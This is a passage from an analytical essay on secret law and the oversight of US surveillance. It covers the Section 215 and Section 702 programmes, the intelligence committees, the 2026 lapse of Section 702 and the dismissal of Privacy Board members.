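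The number of judges who approved the programme is limited evidence for the government's reading of "relevant". Most of them heard only the government, and before August 2013 they were renewing an order that gave no reasons for that reading. Pauley's ruling is better evidence for the defence, because he upheld the programme after hearing both sides. But all six judges on the two later appeals panels also heard both sides and rejected it. The government's reading was arguable, and its officials may well have believed it, but it did much worse when someone argued against it.

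A stronger defence is that officials could not have published the interpretation without revealing the method. Announcing that "relevant" covered all phone records would have told terrorists that the NSA was probably collecting theirs. A court can usually publish its legal reasoning and black out the target's name, but here the legal conclusion was almost the same as the secret.

The Privacy Board argued that the purpose and framework of a domestic collection programme should be open to public debate even when its operations are classified. Congress could have debated whether the government might collect records in bulk without discussing which companies supplied them or how analysts searched them. This would have made the programme somewhat less secret. After the leaks, Congress held that debate, and in 2015 it publicly designed a replacement under which the phone companies kept the records.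 Its members evidently thought that a programme with a publicly known legal basis could still be useful.

Secrecy also let one doubtful interpretation support another. Kollar-Kotelly's opinion rested partly on limits specific to internet traffic. The government used the opinion to justify a phone programme without those limits. No outside lawyer could point out the difference because neither the opinion nor the government's use of it was public.

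### An unnamed company wins in court

A more recent dispute concerned which companies the government could compel to help with Section 702 surveillance. The law applied to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that covered telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services such as e-mail, and remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public. It also covered any "other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage.

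In 2022 a company received a directive to assist and asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to change it. The company accepted that one part of its business fell within the definition but argued that another part did not. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with the company (*In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive*, 2022). He did not appoint an amicus, explaining that the company already had capable lawyers and that he had only 30 days to rule.

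Contreras first decided that the definition applied to each service separately, so a company that runs an e-mail system is a communications provider when it handles e-mail, but not necessarily in everything else it does. He then asked whether the disputed service gave customers the ability to send or receive communications. He compared the service to a mobile phone, which lets its owner use a communication service but does not provide one.

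The government argued that the company at least belonged in the last category, for other communication service providers. Contreras applied a standard rule that courts read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The earlier items were all communication services, so the last category had to mean something similar. He also found that the company lacked the necessary access to communications. Other surveillance laws used broader language about who had to help, which suggested to him that Congress had meant Section 702 to be narrower.

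The government said it needed the company's help to obtain critical intelligence. Contreras replied that this need could not change the meaning of the statute and that if officials wanted broader powers, their "recourse is with Congress". The government appealed and lost in 2023. The case is good evidence that the secret court's judges can resist the government on an important legal question when an opponent appears before them.

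The government released both opinions on 23 August 2023 but redacted every description of the service. Contreras's final order excused the company from assisting when it was engaged in a certain activity, but the government blacked out the words describing that activity.

Outsiders could still learn something from the opinions. ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), published by a law firm that advises technology companies, concluded that providers could challenge a directive one service at a time. But readers could not tell which companies the ruling protected. emptywheel's *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* suggested that the case might concern encrypted messages, and readers of the blog proposed Apple and Signal. These guesses were apparently wrong, as the New York Times reported in April 2024 that the case concerned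 data centres for cloud computing.

According to the opinion, the government did not argue that the service was a remote computing service, although that category seems to naturally fit a company that rents storage or processing to the public. The disputed business may therefore have been something more basic, such as housing and powering other companies' machines. If so, the government could probably already compel many ordinary cloud providers to assist, and the ruling mainly protected the companies that owned the buildings.

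### A definition broader than its stated purpose

The Biden administration took the dispute to Congress, which changed the definition in April 2024 when it renewed Section 702. The new wording added any other "service provider" with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. A company no longer had to provide a communication service or have access to the communications themselves. The final text exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but still covered a very wide range of businesses.

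According to a Brennan Center for Justice (2024) letter signed by 25 organisations, the type of company in the court case was classified, so the administration concealed it by proposing broad, vague wording instead of simply adding data centres to the list. The Intercept attributes the wording to House Republicans, but agrees that an amendment about data centres alone would have been narrower.

Critics objected that almost every business provides some service and has a computer or a wireless router. The letter warned that a small company might be unable to pick out one target's messages and might have to give the NSA direct access to its equipment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the government could make commercial landlords help it obtain their tenants' communications. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, called the provision one of the most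 "dramatic and terrifying" expansions of surveillance authority in history.

The Justice Department considered the change technical. It pointed out that Section 702 surveillance could still target only foreigners abroad, and it promised in writing to use the new definition only for the type of company in the court case. Wyden replied that the promise would not bind a future administration, or even the current one.

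The landlord example may be unlikely, since an internet company can supply the NSA with the same messages more easily. The critics' objection to relying on the government's promise was stronger. The company in the 2022 case won because the statute's wording excluded it. A landlord who received a directive under the new definition would have a much weaker legal argument and would have to trust the government to keep its promise.

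Section 215 was a narrow public text that had acquired a broad secret meaning, while the 2024 definition was a broad public text that officials promised to apply narrowly, to a type of company they would not name. In both cases, reading the statute would have misled the public about what the government was doing. People can at least see a power written in broad text and object to it, but a later administration can use all of that power without changing the law or asking a judge for a new interpretation.

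Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, admitted that the provision "could have been drafted better". He urged senators to pass it anyway, because amending it would have made Congress miss the deadline for renewing Section 702, and promised to narrow it later. In the same debate he said the company had raised its objection in connection with data centres. He also said the court had told Congress to close the loophole, but Contreras had written in the ruling only that the government could ask Congress for a broader law.

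On 9 May 2024 the 25 organisations asked the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to declassify the type of company, so that Congress could name it in a narrower law. They argued that the New York Times and several senators had already revealed it, and that any foreign target likely to react would already have done so. Official confirmation can sometimes do harm that a press report does not, for instance by removing a foreign government's doubts, but that seems a weak reason to keep the type classified, given how much the committee's own chairman had said in public.

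The organisations relied on a rule that lets senior officials declassify information when the public interest outweighs the likely damage. The Director of National Intelligence had recently used the same power to disclose that Section 702 had three certifications, covering foreign governments, counterterrorism and weapons proliferation (ODNI, 2023). The government can therefore disclose the outline of a programme without a leak or a court order.

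Warner later proposed limiting the new definition to the type of company at issue in the court's opinion. Because that type was still classified, his text referred to the redacted opinion instead of naming data centres. Companies would have had to consult that redacted opinion to find out whether a public law applied to them. Reformers disliked this but generally preferred it to the existing wording. In December 2024 congressional negotiators dropped the proposal from the annual defence bill. Warner's spokesperson pointed to reports that Republicans had blocked it, while The Intercept faulted Democrats for not pressing harder.

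The definition is in the same title of the 1978 Act as Section 702, so its future depends on how Congress responds to the June 2026 lapse. It presumably still governs the directives that remain in force until the current certifications expire. The lapse did not resolve the dispute over which companies the law should cover. Renewing the old text unchanged would restore the broad wording, while a new bill could name data centres or return to the earlier definition.

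### The duty to publish significant opinions

Goitein and Patel describe several bills, introduced after the Snowden disclosures, that would require the executive branch to declassify the surveillance court's significant opinions or publish summaries of them. The Privacy Board also recommended reviewing older opinions and encouraged judges to keep their legal analysis separate from sensitive facts, so that officials could release the analysis more easily.

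The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Director of National Intelligence, consulting the Attorney General, to review every decision, order or opinion of the two surveillance courts that contains a significant interpretation of law. The director must publish each one as fully as is practicable, with redactions if necessary. If national security requires withholding the whole document, the government must instead publish an unclassified statement summarising the interpretation. A 2024 amendment gave officials 180 days to finish each review once they have started it.

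The duty has changed what outsiders can learn. The government released the court's April 2023 opinion on Section 702 in July 2023. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* reports that the court approved a highly sensitive technique only after hearing an amicus, and that the government changed its rules on targeting and handling data to address the objections. Before 2013, the public would probably not have known that such a case existed. Publication has made many of these secrets shallower, in Pozen's terms.

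Publication has done less to show how far an interpretation extends. The government published the 2022 provider ruling more than seven months after Contreras wrote it, although the appeal may explain much of the delay. The published version included the legal test but not the facts to which he had applied it. The executive branch also largely decides which interpretations are significant and what to black out, even though the opinions may concern its own conduct.

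It is unclear whether the duty would have exposed the phone-records interpretation in 2006. The law covers orders as well as opinions, so Howard's order would have qualified if officials had recognised that it contained a significant interpretation. But Howard gave almost no reasoning, and officials could have withheld the order and issued a summary instead. In the summary, they might have explained that "relevant" could cover the records of people with no known link to terrorism, or disclosed only that the court had interpreted a provision on business records.

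Older opinions have been harder to obtain. The ACLU asked the surveillance courts to recognise a First Amendment right of access to their significant opinions, but the courts held that they had no power to consider the request. In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over the dissent of Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor.

The 2015 duty applies only to the surveillance courts. Government departments also interpret statutes, usually without asking a judge. Freedom of information law requires them to make many of their binding interpretations public, but it exempts classified material. If the Commerce Department adopted a classified reading of which cloud customers a provider must report, the 2015 Act would not require anyone to publish it.

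## Informed but silenced: the intelligence committees

Members of the Senate and House intelligence committees knew years before the public did that the government was using Section 215 to collect phone records in bulk, and a few of them objected strongly. Congress had created the committees to oversee such programmes, yet these members could neither stop this one nor tell voters what it was.

Congress delegates oversight of secret programmes to a few legislators, who learn the secrets, and the rest rely on their judgement when they vote. Legislators rely on other committees too, but a senator who doubts the Agriculture Committee's advice on farm subsidies can ask a farmers' group or an economist. Checking the intelligence committee's advice usually means reading classified documents in a secure room, with little outside help.

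### What a briefed member can do

A legislator can receive every briefing the law requires and still have no effect on a programme. To change it, they need to understand it well enough to argue about it and then win other members' votes, and secrecy makes both harder.

The tightest restrictions apply to covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members of Congress about an operation: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration was similarly restrictive with STELLARWIND. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed four committee leaders, including Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee. In a handwritten letter to Cheney that day, Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and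 could not consult staff or counsel, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, "much less endorse" it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed part of the programme. Until then, the administration could count him among the legislators it had informed, and the public could not know that he had objected.

Members often lack help even when the whole committee receives a briefing. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, draws on interviews with more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. Zegart found that few of the members' personal aides had security clearances, and that these were nearly always too low for much of the committees' work. One committee aide estimated that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified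 material. In 2021, the Senate agreed to let each senator have one personal aide with the higher clearance.

The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in congressional debate, so a senator could warn the public by reading out a secret there without going to prison. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But under the 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee, a senator who discloses secrets without permission risks censure, removal from the committee or expulsion from the Senate.

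The same resolution provides a lawful way to publish. The committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. This is of little use to a dissenter, who would first have to persuade a majority of the committee.

### Why few members look hard

Scholars disagree about how much control legislators lose when they leave decisions to expert agencies. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators and another that trusts legislative oversight to prevent this.

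The best-known argument for optimism comes from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", legislators look for problems themselves by holding hearings, reading documents and inspecting an agency's work. In "fire alarms", they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups spot problems and complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of time and may uncover violations that no voter cares about, while a legislator who settles a complaint gets the credit. On this view, a Congress that holds few hearings may still be supervising agencies well.

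Oversight that relies on complaints works for a pensioner whose cheque doesn't arrive, but not for someone whose phone records are in a secret database, because that person doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, made this mistake at a hearing in October 2013, when he argued that the lack of specific complaints over ten years showed that the surveillance programmes were respecting privacy. Vladeck, who was testifying, asked who would have complained. Rogers replied that "you can't have your privacy violated if you don't know" about it.

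Some insiders can still raise an alarm, including agency employees, inspectors general and companies that receive orders. But companies usually have to keep the orders secret, and employees may fear for their careers. The intelligence committees therefore have to rely much more on patrols than other committees do.

Zegart explains why members have little reason to do that work. Voters care more about domestic policy, and members can't tell them much about what the committee does. Few interest groups follow intelligence, and no region depends on it as Iowa depends on farming. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told her that serving on the committee never gets anyone a bridge built.

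Few members had worked in intelligence, and they had little time to become experts. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. The House limited members to four two-year terms on its committee, and the Senate limited them to eight years until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half that time. Between 1975 and 2008, only 15% of the Senate committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 30% on the Armed Services Committee. Supporters of term limits argued that the limits would stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart replies that Congress does not apply this reasoning to the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger.

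The committees' power over money is also weaker than it looks. They authorise spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money, and agencies can appeal to the appropriators when an intelligence committee refuses. Zegart describes a satellite programme that the appropriators kept funding even though the Senate intelligence committee voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel it. Other committees also depend on the appropriators, but they can complain in public when an agency bypasses them.

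Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House intelligence committee and 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2005. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because, as she acknowledges, hearing counts leave out staff inquiries and the plans that agencies drop because they expect trouble from Congress. More usefully, she concludes that more briefings would not help much unless members learned to ask better questions.

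### The warnings of 2011

In May 2011 Congress had to decide whether to extend Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the surveillance court had approved the collection of nearly everyone's phone records. On 26 May Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Act. Udall gave a similar warning, but neither senator could say what the interpretation was.

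The two senators had proposed an amendment criticising officials for secretly reinterpreting public laws. They withdrew it when Feinstein, the committee's chairman, promised a hearing on the subject. That day the Senate voted 72 to 23 to extend Section 215 for four years, and the House agreed by 250 to 153.

A warning without details is easy to dismiss. A senator who had not read the classified material could not tell whether Wyden had found a serious abuse or merely disliked a defensible legal opinion. Journalists and civil-liberties groups noticed his speeches but had to guess which records he meant.

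The executive branch had tried to inform the rest of Congress. In February 2011 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a short classified paper that described the bulk collection of phone records and some of the NSA's violations. The department asked the committees to let every member of Congress read the paper before the vote. The Senate committee invited all senators to read it. The House committee, under Rogers, did not pass it on to the whole House, although it had offered members a similar paper before a vote in 2010. About ninety representatives had entered Congress since then.

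The House committee said in its defence that Rogers had invited all members to classified briefings where they could ask questions. Justin Amash, a Republican who had entered the House in 2011, later said that members who didn't know what was going on had to guess, and might as well ask whether the government had a moon base or a talking bear. Those members would have known what to ask about if they had seen the paper.

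The executive branch deserves some credit for writing the paper and asking the committees to circulate it. It also benefited when they did not. Government lawyers later argued that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by extending Section 215, even though many representatives had probably never heard of that interpretation.

### Clapper's answer

At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden tried to get the facts on the public record. He already knew the answer when he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly."

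The answer was false. Wyden's office had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before, and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, but he let it stand. After the Snowden disclosures began in June, Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then apologised to the committee, calling his answer "clearly erroneous" and saying he had been thinking about the contents of communications and had forgotten about Section 215. His general counsel, Robert Litt, later said that Clapper had not seen the question in advance, and that officials had told Wyden's staff about the mistake but could not correct it publicly because the programme was classified.

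It is hard to know whether Clapper lied or misunderstood. His first explanation suggests that he chose his words to protect a secret, while his second describes an honest mistake. It matters more for oversight that other committee members also knew about the programme and none publicly corrected him. They could have closed the hearing to discuss his answer, but that would not have helped the public, who had just heard the head of American intelligence deny something true.

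### The CIA and the committee's computers

The committee's dispute with the CIA began with its investigation of the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. From 2009, Senate staff read more than six million pages of CIA records in a building the agency provided. They worked on a CIA computer network, with a section reserved for their files. On the network they found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. CIA officials thought the staff should not have had those drafts, and in January 2014 they searched the staff's section of the network to find out how the staff had got them.

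Feinstein had been one of the Senate's leading defenders of the NSA. On 11 March 2014 she told the Senate that the CIA might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. John Brennan, the agency's director, publicly denied that it had hacked into Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly gained or arranged access to the Senate staff's files, and that the three specialists had not been candid with investigators. The inspector general also found no factual basis for the CIA's criminal complaint against the staff, and Brennan apologised.

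The CIA was able to search the files of the committee investigating it because the committee was working on the CIA's own machines. The CIA did have a legitimate reason to investigate a possible security breach, and the rules for the shared network were unclear. A review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, partly for that reason.

Even so, the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek publication, and in December 2014 it released a long summary of its report after arguing with the executive branch for months over redactions. Wyden and Udall had faced similar secrecy rules in 2011, but this time the chairman and most of the committee wanted to publish.

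### A vote without a debate in 2026

The committee's majority can also stop members from discussing a secret programme in private. Each year the committee writes a bill authorising intelligence activities, with most of the details in a classified annex. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules, but the public may not. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that Wyden proposed two amendments to the annex in May. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the filing deadline. Wyden appealed, and on 20 May the committee set his appeal aside by nine votes to eight, with every Republican on one side and every Democrat and independent on the other.

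Wyden wrote that he had submitted the amendments five days before the committee considered the bill, and that the majority had not let him describe the activities that worried him. He could not recall the committee refusing to consider an amendment to the annex in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, citing concerns about the procedure and the activities, but the committee advanced it 14 to 3. Outsiders cannot judge whether those concerns are justified. If Wyden was late, Cotton had a procedural reason for his ruling, but the committee could have discussed the activities anyway.

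The committee also voted nine to eight against Wyden's amendment to protect whistleblowers, the people most able to raise an alarm about a secret programme. But the bill kept a provision to help them get guidance on approaching the committees.

The bill would also bring the committees into the regulation of AI chips. At least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology, including advanced chips, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and the two committees a risk assessment. The committees would learn about a proposed export in time to object, but they would not get a vote on it.

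### The committees' defence

Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the Senate committee's senior Republican, defended the phone-records programme as soon as it became public. Chambliss said that every senator had been told about it. Both committees had received briefings and court documents for years, and Congress had extended Section 215 twice after the executive branch prepared its papers. The defenders argued that the committees had mostly approved of what they learned. On this view, Wyden and Udall had lost an argument, and their disagreement didn't mean that their committee had failed.

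The committee's later votes support this account. In October 2013, after the programme had become public, it voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept bulk collection and added some limits. Most members had presumably stayed quiet in 2011 because they thought the programme was worth having, not because secrecy rules stopped them from objecting.

Private pressure also sometimes works. The NSA stopped its bulk collection of internet metadata in 2011. Wyden and Udall say they spent much of that year asking officials for evidence that the program was useful, and that officials could not provide any. The government said it stopped for operational and resource reasons, which may be another way of saying that the program was not useful enough.

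The defence is weak because the committee did not represent Congress very well. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first disclosure, an amendment by Amash to cut off money for bulk collection failed in the House by only 217 votes to 205. Two years later, large majorities in both chambers voted to end the programme. Opinion may have changed for other reasons, including the Privacy Board's report. But delegation depends on committee members deciding roughly as their colleagues would if they knew the same facts, and on this programme they apparently did not. Voters, who had never heard of the choice, could not hold the members responsible for it either.

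### What a sunset changes

Members who cannot persuade a majority to stop a programme may still be able to block its renewal if the legal power behind it has a sunset, a date on which the power expires unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to pass a law to keep the power, instead of critics having to pass one to end it.

Section 215 shows how much the effect of a sunset clause depends on what legislators know. In 2011 Congress extended the section unchanged. Many representatives, including most critics, did not know about the phone-records programme. The next sunset, in 2015, forced another decision and gave critics the same leverage, but by then everyone knew about the programme, and Congress banned bulk collection.

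Section 702 has had an expiration date since 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that each renewal has set a new one, and that Congress has generally used renewals to change the law. According to ODNI, the 2024 renewal required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. It also gave certain members of Congress and their staff access to the surveillance court's proceedings.

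Congress can also add new powers to a bill that must pass. The 2024 renewal added the broad definition of a service provider and made international drug trafficking a subject of foreign intelligence under the Act. The surveillance court approved a separate Section 702 certification for drugs in April 2025. A sunset therefore guarantees a debate, but Congress may either narrow or expand the power.

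### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress could not agree on a long renewal and postponed the date to 12 June. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that wants a warrant requirement, described months of temporary postponements.

In early June, Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, seemed to support Cotton's proposal for a three-year extension. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats objected that Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred some of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over their mortgages. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the extension (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). Seven Republicans were among the 52, and opponents also complained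 that the bill lacked new privacy protections.

On 11 June the House rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Trump had tied renewal to an unrelated election bill (ASA, *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*, 2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June, for the first time since Congress enacted it.

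The lapse is weak evidence that sunsets make Congress examine a programme carefully, because many Democrats who normally supported Section 702 opposed renewing it because of Pulte. Their objection was still relevant to surveillance, since officials can misuse a database they are allowed to search without a warrant. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, compared giving Pulte access to putting a machine gun in a five-year-old's hands.

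### Why collection continued

The surveillance continued after the law expired because the surveillance court's reported approval of March 2026 outlasted the law by about nine months. Court approval shortly before a law expires can therefore keep a programme running for most of a year after Congress lets the law lapse.

Himes said before the lapse that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. Rick Crawford, the House committee's Republican chairman, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to doubt both concerns. The law's transition rules, which keep existing directives in force, expressly preserve the companies' protection. There is also a 2008 surveillance court ruling on the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. That Act expired while the government was trying to make a company obey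 a directive, and the court ruled that the directive remained in force and that the court could still enforce it. Section 702's transition rules use similar language to that Act's.

A transition period keeps agencies from losing all their collection overnight because of a political quarrel, and it gives legislators less reason to accept a bad bill at the last minute. But it weakens the sunset, since the executive branch can keep using the power while it waits for a more favorable vote.

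Two committee chairmen posed another threat to the sunset. On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. They may have intended only a precaution. But STELLARWIND had begun on the president's authority alone, and if the president could also replace an expired surveillance law with his own order, Congress would lose much of the control that a sunset is supposed to give it.

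### The fight over renewal

Jay Clayton, whom Trump had nominated on the day of the House vote, was Director of National Intelligence by August, which removed the Democrats' objection to Pulte. In November the director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), they warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) had quoted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff making a similar argument in June. These officials know far more than the public about the programme's value, but they also want to keep the programme.

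Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress takes office in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the intelligence committee, wants to renew Section 702 before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is likely to chair the House committee next year, also wants Congress to act before January, because he expects "a very different 702" if it waits. Warner wants a renewal this year too. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them.

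*As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. They have a good argument, because if it were included, members could reject the surveillance provision only by rejecting the whole bill. The sunset would then have set a deadline without leading to a separate vote on the power. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

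Members can already choose between a House bill that would extend Section 702 unchanged and a Senate bill that would require warrants for searches aimed at Americans and narrow the definition of a service provider. They also have more public evidence than legislators had in 2011. The FBI's count of search terms for Americans fell steeply after 2022, then rose by about 34% in 2025, from 5,518 in 2024. ODNI calls this a slight increase, and supporters of either bill can cite the figures.

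In the spring Cotton and Warner asked the executive branch to publish the surveillance court's March order, its latest ruling on the programme, within 15 days, but the order was still secret in early December. If Congress does nothing before the order expires, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States.

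## Independence: the Privacy Board and the power to remove its members

In 2011 Senators Wyden and Udall could read the secret interpretation of Section 215 but could not tell voters what it was, although no president could dismiss them for objecting. Members of the Privacy Board could read classified files and publish their conclusions, but President Trump dismissed three of them in January 2025.

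Independence has at least three parts. Access to information means that an overseer can get an agency's records and question its staff even if the agency objects. Freedom to publish means that the overseer can publish its conclusions without the agency rewriting them. Security of tenure means that the officials under review cannot dismiss the overseer.

Overseers with secure tenure do not always have independent access to information or freedom to publish. The surveillance court's judges cannot lose their judgeships for ruling against the government, but they depend on the government for their facts. The Privacy Board had a good deal of access to information and freedom to publish, but its members had weak protection against removal. This mattered little until a president removed some of them.

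### A board inside the White House

Congress created the board in 2004 because the commission on the September 2001 attacks thought the government's new powers needed stronger checks. Judge Reggie Walton recounted the board's history in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Walton had rebuked the NSA in 2009 while serving on the surveillance court.

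The first version of the Privacy Board was weak in its placement, its members' job security and its access to records. Congress put the board in the Executive Office of the President, under the president's general supervision, and the president could remove any of its five members at will. The board could ask for classified records, but the Director of National Intelligence or the Attorney General could withhold them on national security grounds.

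White House officials then edited the board's first annual report to Congress without telling the members first. The Washington Post counted more than 200 revisions. One removed a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials themselves thought might cause problems for civil liberties. Board member Lanny Davis resigned over the edits, and told Congress in July 2007 that members could not oversee anything independently while the White House treated them as its staff.

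Congress rebuilt the board the next month as an independent agency, though still within the executive branch. The Senate now had to confirm all five members, not just the chairman and vice-chairman as before, and members served fixed terms. Congress deleted the wording that had members serve at the president's pleasure and placed the board under his general supervision. It also required the board to report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, to include dissenting views, and to publish as much as secrecy rules allowed.

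Some limits remained. Congress considered letting the board issue subpoenas but decided against it, so a majority of members must ask the Attorney General to subpoena anyone outside the executive branch. In 2015 Congress barred the board from information about covert action. The 2007 law did not say whether a president could remove members before their term ended.

### What a missing quorum prevents

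The board needs three members for many of its official tasks, including adopting a report or making a recommendation in its own name. With fewer, its staff can continue existing work and a remaining member can still give a personal opinion, but an agency or a court has much less reason to pay attention to that opinion.

The board had lost its quorum several times before anyone was dismissed. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and no full-time chairman until May 2013. It lacked a quorum again from January 2017 to October 2018, and had a single member for part of that time. Until Congress changed the rule in 2018, only a chairman could hire staff, so the office shrank too. Another gap followed in 2021 and early 2022. Presidents of both parties were slow to nominate members, and the Senate was slow to confirm them.

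A quorum rule can weaken oversight of the executive branch, because a president can leave a watchdog unable to act by nominating nobody. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum rules among the ways Congress can limit a president's control of an agency, because the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees and leave the agency unable to act. This reasoning makes sense for a regulator, whose inaction restrains the executive branch, but a watchdog's inaction gives the executive branch more freedom.

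### What the board did with its access

In July 2014, six months after a majority of the board found the bulk collection of phone records unlawful, the board reported that the core of the Section 702 programme was lawful and valuable. In about thirty of the cases it reviewed, Section 702 surveillance had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, whereas the phone-records programme had arguably identified one suspect. The two reports make it unlikely that the board wanted only to please civil-liberties groups or the agencies.

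In its 2014 report, the board also warned that parts of Section 702 came close to being unconstitutional. Its members worried about the unknown number of Americans' messages collected, the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, and officials' searches for particular Americans. At the board's request, the government declassified more than a hundred facts for the report, which courts came to rely on. Walton cites an appeals court that said in 2019 that it had drawn its description of Section 702 "in large part" from the board's account.

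Two of those worries were central to the surveillance court's confrontation with the NSA in 2016 and 2017. But the board apparently did not discover the improper searches that caused the confrontation, though some may have been happening while it was writing its report. A right to see any record is of limited use if reviewers don't know which records to ask for.

In February 2016 the board reviewed progress on the 22 recommendations in its two 2014 reports and found that the government had adopted each one in full or in part, or had taken significant steps towards doing so. This count is generous, since a significant step may fall well short of adoption, and the board was judging its own influence. The recommendations also varied a lot in difficulty. Ending bulk collection took an act of Congress, while another recommendation asked NSA analysts to explain in more detail why they had chosen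 a target. Still, the board got some response to every recommendation, even though it had no power to order anyone to act.

The Board's second report on Section 702, in September 2023, had less success. All five members thought the programme valuable and wanted Congress to renew it with changes. The Board also recommended, by three votes to two, that the FBI get the surveillance court's approval for its searches for Americans. The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought this would make the programme far less useful for preventing attacks. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

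The majority in 2023 consisted of the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. Trump removed these three sixteen months later. They were also the board's only Democrats, so their votes on Section 702 may not have been the reason.

### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official e-mailed the members telling them to resign within two days or lose their positions. Neither LeBlanc nor Felten resigned, and the White House dismissed both, according to the Clearinghouse's case summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. In their *Complaint*, LeBlanc and Felten (2025) noted that the Senate had twice confirmed LeBlanc unanimously, the second time for a term ending in January 2028.

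Franklin's time on the board was due to end on 29 January anyway, and DiZinno had already left. Felten's term expired the same day, but the law let him stay for up to another year if nobody replaced him. If Trump had dismissed no one, Felten, LeBlanc and Williams would have kept the quorum until January 2026. The dismissals left only Williams. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their lawsuit that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed.

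The same dates also show that secure tenure alone would have done little to protect the Board's independence. Trump could have nominated people to three of the five seats within days of taking office and soon had a majority he had chosen. Or he could have nominated nobody and waited a year for the Board to lose its quorum.

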